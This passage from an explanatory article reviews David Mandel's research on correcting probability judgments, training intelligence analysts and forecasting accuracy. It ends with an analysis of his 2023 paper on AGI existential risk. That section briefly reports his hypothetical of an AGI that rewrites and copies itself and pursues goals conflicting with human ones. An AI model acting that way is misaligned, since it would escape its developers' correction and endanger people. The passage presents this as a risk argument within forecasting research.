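Because the tribe probabilities added up to far more than 100%, the researchers could improve them without knowing the answer. They replaced each analyst's four numbers with the closest set that sums to 100%. If someone gives 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, so each number drops by five points. This reduced the average error across all 50 analysts from 0.23 to 0.15. Dividing each number by the total worked slightly better, reducing the error to 0.13. Averaging the corrected judgments of all 50 analysts reduced it to 0.09, and averaging those of only three achieved most of the gain.

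These improvements are less impressive than they look, because the corrected and combined judgments of 50 trained analysts were barely more accurate than the population figures printed in their instructions. Repeating each tribe's share of the population would have given an error of about 0.095, and ignoring the evidence and giving each tribe 25% would have given about 0.135. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami also found that averaging reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount. However, the analysts' ranking of the tribes kept improving as the group grew, which did not happen with random answers, so combining the analysts' judgments did bring out some real knowledge.

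Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin again found large gains from both steps. In their experiment, combined judgments were less accurate after people used ACH than before, and the difference grew with group size.

A more elaborate method gives people with coherent answers more influence over the average. An analyst whose four probabilities sum to 100% gets full weight, and one who answers 50% for every tribe gets about 8% of that. In a 2013 study with general-knowledge questions, Mandel and others found that such weighting substantially improved accuracy, but in the tribe task it did slightly worse than a plain average. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami suggested that coherence on general-knowledge questions may also be a sign of who knows the facts. In the tribe task everyone had the same facts, so there were fewer differences in knowledge for the weights to reflect.

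### Training in probability

Mandel's lesson for analysts takes about 20 minutes and teaches them to turn percentages into counts of people. His 2009 talk uses the example of the suspected insurgent from the first section. The trainee draws a tree that splits 1,000 local people into insurgents and others, then splits each group by test result to get the answer of 20%.

Analysts can also use the same tree to work out the chances if the suspect tests negative. Ten insurgents and 540 others test negative, so the chance that he is an insurgent is 10 in 550, or about 2%, and the chance that he isn't is 540 in 550, or about 98%. The lesson uses a pair of answers like these to show that the probabilities of a hypothesis and its opposite must add up to 100%.

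Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, tested the lesson on 43 trainees at the Canadian Forces School of Military Intelligence. They solved eight problems before the lesson and eight matching ones afterwards. In one problem, a stranger belongs to one of two equally large groups and has a trait shared by 42% of Group A and 2% of Group B. The probability that he belongs to Group A is 42/44, or 95%. People who confuse the probability of the trait given the group with the probability of the group given the trait tend to answer 42% for A and 2% for B, which add up to 44% instead of 100%.

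Excluding three people who had mostly answered "50%", the share of trainees whose probabilities added up correctly on all eight problems rose from 54% to 83%. The share who always chose the group they had rated as more likely rose from 53% to 83%. It is a bit alarming that almost half of the trainees had at first picked the group they considered less likely at least once.

There was no control group, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The second test came right after the lesson, so it could not show whether the skill lasts, but other research gives some reason to expect that it does. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* describes an experiment by Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer in which people who learned to put numbers into the formula had mostly lost the skill after five weeks, while those who learned with counts and trees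 kept it.

### Training in calibration

Calibration has proved harder to teach. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, gave 70 Canadian analysts a commercial online course that takes three to four hours. One exercise asks people whether they would rather bet on their answer being right or on a spin of a wheel whose odds of winning equal their stated confidence, with a $1,000 prize either way. If they prefer the wheel, they should lower their confidence. Another tells them to assume their answer is wrong and explain why.

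Before and after the course, the analysts answered questions about the populations of large cities. In one task, they judged whether statements were true or false and gave their confidence in each answer. In the other, they gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right number. Averaged over both tasks, their overconfidence fell from 21 percentage points to one.

The average looks nearly perfect because two opposite errors offset each other. The analysts' ranges had been much too narrow before the course, and they improved. On the true-or-false statements, the analysts were already underconfident, and the course made them more so. People who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had lowered confidence in general rather than teaching analysts to judge how much they knew. This study had no control group either,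 but the result matches what Mandel and Tetlock had predicted for one-sided warnings. If the course has the same effect on real forecasts, it would make an office like Barnes's less accurate.

Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, tested whether feedback improves calibration. In two experiments with 610 and 871 people, participants chose the larger of two cities and stated their confidence. Some learned after each answer whether they were right. Others also got a score that rewarded well-placed confidence and a summary of whether they were over- or underconfident. Neither group became better calibrated than a control group. The score came from a rule designed to be easy to understand. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, had argued that scoring rules for training must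 do more than give people no reason to misstate their beliefs.

Other researchers have had more success with training. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students forecast American college football games for 11 weeks, and found that less than half an hour of training modestly reduced overconfidence. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that a lesson of under an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in the US forecasting tournaments. Participants in both studies practised on real forecasts over weeks or years, which may matter more than the scoring rule. An agency should find out whether its analysts are overconfident or underconfident before it buys a course.

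### Words and numbers

Readers can misunderstand even a good judgment. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate described a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". When a policymaker asked Sherman Kent what that meant, Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase. Mandel and Tetlock recount that their answers ranged from odds of one to four (20%) to odds of four to one (80%).

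People read such phrases differently because ordinary English doesn't tie them to numbers, so readers rely on their own habits and expectations about the event. Agencies have responded with official lists that give each phrase a range, such as 55% to 80% for "likely" on the US list. Dhami, Mandel and colleagues (2015) judged the agencies' emphasis on verbal probabilities ineffective in *Improving Intelligence Analysis with Decision Science* and recommended numbers wherever feasible.

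Mandel and Irwin tested the lists in a 2021 experiment. They showed participants probabilities as words, numbers or both, and measured how closely the participants' interpretations matched an official list. The match was closer with numbers than with words. Using both worked about as well as using numbers alone, so an agency could keep its familiar phrases if it printed the numbers beside them.

Many analysts object that numbers suggest false precision. A reader who sees "70%" may think that the analyst can tell 70% from 68%. But an analyst who is unsure can write "60% to 80%", which at least shows how imprecise the estimate is. Dhami and Mandel argued in a 2021 article that training and practice can reduce the drawbacks of numbers, whereas words are inherently vague. In experiments that Irwin and Mandel published in 2023, analysts split about evenly over whether they preferred words or numbers,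 although most thought numbers were more informative.

### Rating sources

Analysts also have to judge the reports they receive. Part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003 rested on an informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented his account of a biological weapons programme. Many services rate reports with the Admiralty code, which grades the reliability of a source from A to F and the credibility of the information from 1 to 6.

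The code doesn't explain how to combine the two ratings. If a source with an excellent record reports something that seems improbable, one analyst may believe the report because of the record, while another doubts it because of the content. Mandel and Tetlock cite a study in which analysts estimated the probability that information was accurate from its two ratings. Analysts gave inconsistent answers when the ratings conflicted, and they agreed with one another less as the ratings grew further apart. In 2025, Mandel, Megan Kelly, David Budescu and Dhami published another study of how the two ratings affect judgments of information quality.

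There is little public evidence that this research has changed agencies' practice. The Canadian military school let Mandel test his lesson on its courses, and its senior instructor preferred the insurgent example to the original medical one, but cooperating in a study is not a change in policy. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (2024) describes "particular enthusiasm" for ACH among the organizations that train analysts. Its first experiment suggests that people may do better by reversing the usual layout of the ACH table, putting hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns.

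## What has Mandel said about expert prediction and the risk from AI?

Mandel has written one paper about the risk from advanced AI, a short preprint that he posted in November 2023. It relies on other people's forecasts, many of them by experts. He had reason to be wary of expert forecasts, because he had already helped study how well social scientists and the leaders of clinical trials forecast, and neither group did well.

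### Trial leaders and social scientists

Mandel co-wrote *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022). In the study, lead investigators of newly registered trials gave the probability that the main result of their own trial would favour the treatment, that they would recruit as many patients as planned, and that the trial would close on time.

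| Event | Trials | Average forecast | How often it happened | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable main result | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 |
| Closing on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 |

The investigators did no better on results than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25, and much worse than that on recruitment and timing. About 27% of comparable trials had closed on time, and forecasting that rate for every trial would have scored 0.14 on timing, far better than the investigators did. They did show some knowledge of their own science, since their forecasts of the main result separated successes from failures moderately well (an area under the ROC curve of 0.76). Their forecasts of timing barely beat guessing (0.55).

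Only 17% of the investigators replied, and they had no incentive to be accurate. Some may have felt they should sound hopeful about their own trials, whatever they believed. The Canadian analysts were forecasting other people's behaviour and had to answer to managers for their mistakes. These differences may explain more of the gap than skill does.

The social scientists had less of a stake in the outcome. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023), which Mandel co-wrote with Dhami, Tetlock and many others, describes two tournaments in which social scientists forecast trends such as gender bias and how positive people feel. On average they were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that a trend will return to its past average, or than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public.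 In the second tournament, 120 teams could use six months of new data but still trailed the public's average forecast on eight of 12 topics, according to the UCLA Anderson Review.

*When expert predictions fail* (2024), which Mandel wrote with Igor Grossmann and two others, attributes the failures to social scientists' theories, which oversimplify causes, confuse levels of analysis (what is true of individuals may not be true of a society) and rarely specify how large an effect should be. A forecaster who knows only that hardship increases prejudice can't predict whether it will rise by 1% or 20%. The article suggests counterfactual thought experiments to get past the most obvious causes. Counterfactual thinking was the subject Mandel started with in the 1990s. According to the article, there is no conclusive evidence that expertise in a subject helps people predict social change. This is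 more cautious than the tournament paper, which had found that scientists did better in their areas of expertise.

### The 2023 paper on AGI

People who forecast the effects of advanced AI have a harder task than the trial leaders, who could have looked up thousands of earlier trials. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, accepts this and examines how large experts and the public think the risk is, rather than estimating it himself. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks, and existential risks are those that threaten to wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

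Mandel argues for taking AGI seriously on the grounds that a machine that could think as well as the best person would already be ahead, because it would think faster. It could probably also rewrite its own code and copy itself, and each improvement would help it make the next, so it might soon be far more intelligent than anyone. If its goals then conflicted with ours, things would probably end badly for us. Researchers call keeping an AI's goals in line with human goals the alignment problem. Forecasters have no data on how often such machines have harmed their makers, so they argue from loose analogies, and Mandel was not surprised that their estimates varied greatly.

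Mandel took his first set of figures from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events and build a reputation for accuracy. He compared the forecasts from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with those from 20 July 2023.

| Metaculus question | November 2022 | July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of human-machine parity in intelligence by 2040 | 60% | 92% |
| Chance of solving alignment before weak (early, limited) AGI | 10% | 5% |
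| Time from weak AGI to superintelligence | 14.2 months | 7.9 months |
| Date of an AI catastrophe, if one happens this century | July 2050 | August 2038 |

The 92% figure refers to a limited form of "parity", which requires a machine to beat at least two of three graduate students, from physics, mathematics and computer science, on a two-hour test. Mandel called the figure "staggering" but noted that a stricter test would have lowered it.

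His other main source was a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Tetlock co-wrote the report on it, which Mandel cites as Karger et al. (2023). The institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about threats to humanity, and paid them for persuasive arguments as well as good forecasts. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For extinction by nuclear weapons, the medians were 0.074% for superforecasters and 0.55% for nuclear experts. Among both superforecasters and experts, the median for AI was just over five times the median for nuclear weapons. In a separate survey of 912 college graduates, the median for AI was 2%.

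Mandel concluded that experts and the public agree AI is the greatest existential risk. He contrasted this with nuclear power, which the public has tended to fear much more than experts have. He added that agreement doesn't show either group is right, since both could be overestimating the danger.

### Precaution and alignment

Mandel gave two opposing warnings. One is that too much precaution could do harm. Humanity will need technologies that don't yet exist to survive in the long run, if only because the Sun will become a red giant in five or six billion years. A civilization that rejects every risky invention might reject one it needs to survive. AGI could also speed up science and make people more prosperous long before then.

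The other is that nobody has an adequate method of keeping AGI aligned. He pointed out that modern Westerners find it hard to relate to the values of ancient Greece and Rome, from which their own civilization came. He thought that expecting a machine to keep to human values while redesigning itself at enormous speed suggested "wishful thinking, if not outright self-deception".

The comparison with Greece and Rome is a good reason not to take lasting alignment for granted, but it is only weak evidence that lasting alignment is impossible. Developers design, test and correct AI systems, and the Romans couldn't do this with modern Westerners. Mandel doesn't discuss any particular method of alignment, so his paper doesn't help readers judge how much such testing and correction might achieve.

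Mandel also worried about an AGI that kept the goals it was given. Human values differ between places and change over time, so an AGI that held firmly to today's goals might become an "inescapable nightmare" for later generations who didn't share them. This warning is more original than the previous one, about an AGI drifting away from human values. Together they mean that people would need a system whose goals changed when theirs did and otherwise stayed fixed, which is harder to specify than obedience to its makers. Mandel doesn't propose a solution, and ends by wondering whether humans are enlightened enough to handle such technology at all.

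### How much agreement was there?

The Metaculus figures come from people who chose to join a forecasting website and answer questions about AI, so the figures may be a poor guide to how other people see the risk. Two of the most striking figures are also conditional. The forecast date of an AI catastrophe assumes that one happens this century, so its move from 2050 to 2038 did not mean that forecasters thought a catastrophe had become more likely.

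Mandel also reported that Metaculus users gave a 41% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurred, would be due to AI. If the chance of any catastrophe were 10%, the chance of one due to AI would be about 4%. The figures for other causes were 33% for nuclear war, 27% for biotechnology, 5% for human-made climate change or attempts to engineer the climate, and 3% for nanotechnology. The five add up to 109%, even without asteroids or natural pandemics. The causes could overlap, since an AI system might start a nuclear war, and different people answered each question. But Mandel corrects this kind of incoherence in analysts' judgments, and he doesn't mention it here. Dividing each figure by the total, as he and his colleagues did with the tribe problem, would lower AI to about 38% and leave it the most likely cause.

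His claim about the public has less support. The 2% for AI doesn't by itself show where AI ranks among threats, and the college graduates' median for extinction by nuclear weapons was also 2%. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that nuclear war would end the human race, and 44% thought so of AI, which ranked seventh of nine threats. When Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked people that year to pick the most likely cause of extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI.

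The 2% also depends heavily on how the researchers asked the question. In a follow-up, they gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction by AI fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. It isn't clear which answer is closer to what people believe, or whether most of them had a definite belief before someone asked. Mandel has spent much of his career studying how wording changes people's answers, so it is odd that his paper uses the 2% without mentioning this.

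Experts and superforecasters both thought AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. But the same superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe more likely than an AI one by 2100, at 4% against 2.13%, as *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Mandel writes in his abstract that people perceive AGI as the greater risk for "world catastrophe or extinction", which was true of these superforecasters for extinction but not for catastrophe.

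The AI experts' estimate of 3% was also about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Mandel noted that the two groups were furthest apart on AI, and attributed this largely to both giving AI higher numbers than other risks. The nuclear estimates support his explanation, because nuclear experts and superforecasters were about sevenfold apart on nuclear extinction. But people who rank risks the same way can still disagree a great deal about how much a government should spend or forbid.

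Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the tournament report, found that four months of argument hardly moved either side. The gap between them may partly reflect who took part. According to a passage of the report that readers quote under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger. In a later project by the institute with 22 people chosen because they disagreed, the concerned experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

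### Forecasts since 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checked 38 of the tournament's short-range questions that now have answers. AI had advanced faster than either group expected. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. One of the four was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

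Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. The data therefore don't support the conclusion that the experts are also closer to the truth about extinction. As in the study of social scientists, individual forecasters did not beat simple rules such as extending the current trend.

The superforecasters' 0.38% does look out of date for another reason. In 2022, they more than quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk when told to suppose that AGI, or AI with a similarly large effect on the economy, arrived by 2070. They gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by that date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of that year. The median superforecaster gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100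 and, if it does arrive, an even chance of its coming by 2047, which implies about a 40% chance by 2047. The participants and definitions differ between the two surveys, but that probably doesn't explain such a large change. If the superforecasters still reasoned as they did in 2022, many would now give a higher risk of extinction.

Experts on the 2026 panel also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming AGI happens, they gave a median date of 2050 and a one-in-four chance of it coming by 2039, which makes the overall chance by 2039 about 20%. The figure in Mandel's paper is 92% by 2040, but the panel set a much higher standard for AGI. It must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

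Expectations haven't moved steadily in one direction either. In the first year after ChatGPT's release, when forecasters were moving their dates for AGI earlier, Mandel described the perceived risk from AI as having the steepest upward path of any existential risk. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasters and finds that they mostly moved their dates back during 2025, to later years, and forward again in the first months of 2026.

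Experts remain worried about harms short of extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years if organizations and governments took no further precautions. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, so the figure isn't comparable to the 3% for extinction. Experts are more hopeful than the public about AI as a whole. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected it to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Mandel had cited a 2023 survey of 305 technology and policy experts in which those who were more concerned than excited outnumbered those who were more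 excited than concerned by two to one.

### Mandel's later work

Mandel doesn't seem to have returned to existential risk. In 2024 he and Irwin published *Beyond bias minimization*, an article on improving intelligence through optimization and human augmentation (extending what analysts can do). It continues his case against relying on techniques that only try to remove bias. Judging by their titles, the other papers he lists for 2024 and 2025 cover subjects such as calibration, source evaluation and combining several people's forecasts, and none deals with AGI or analysts' use of language models.
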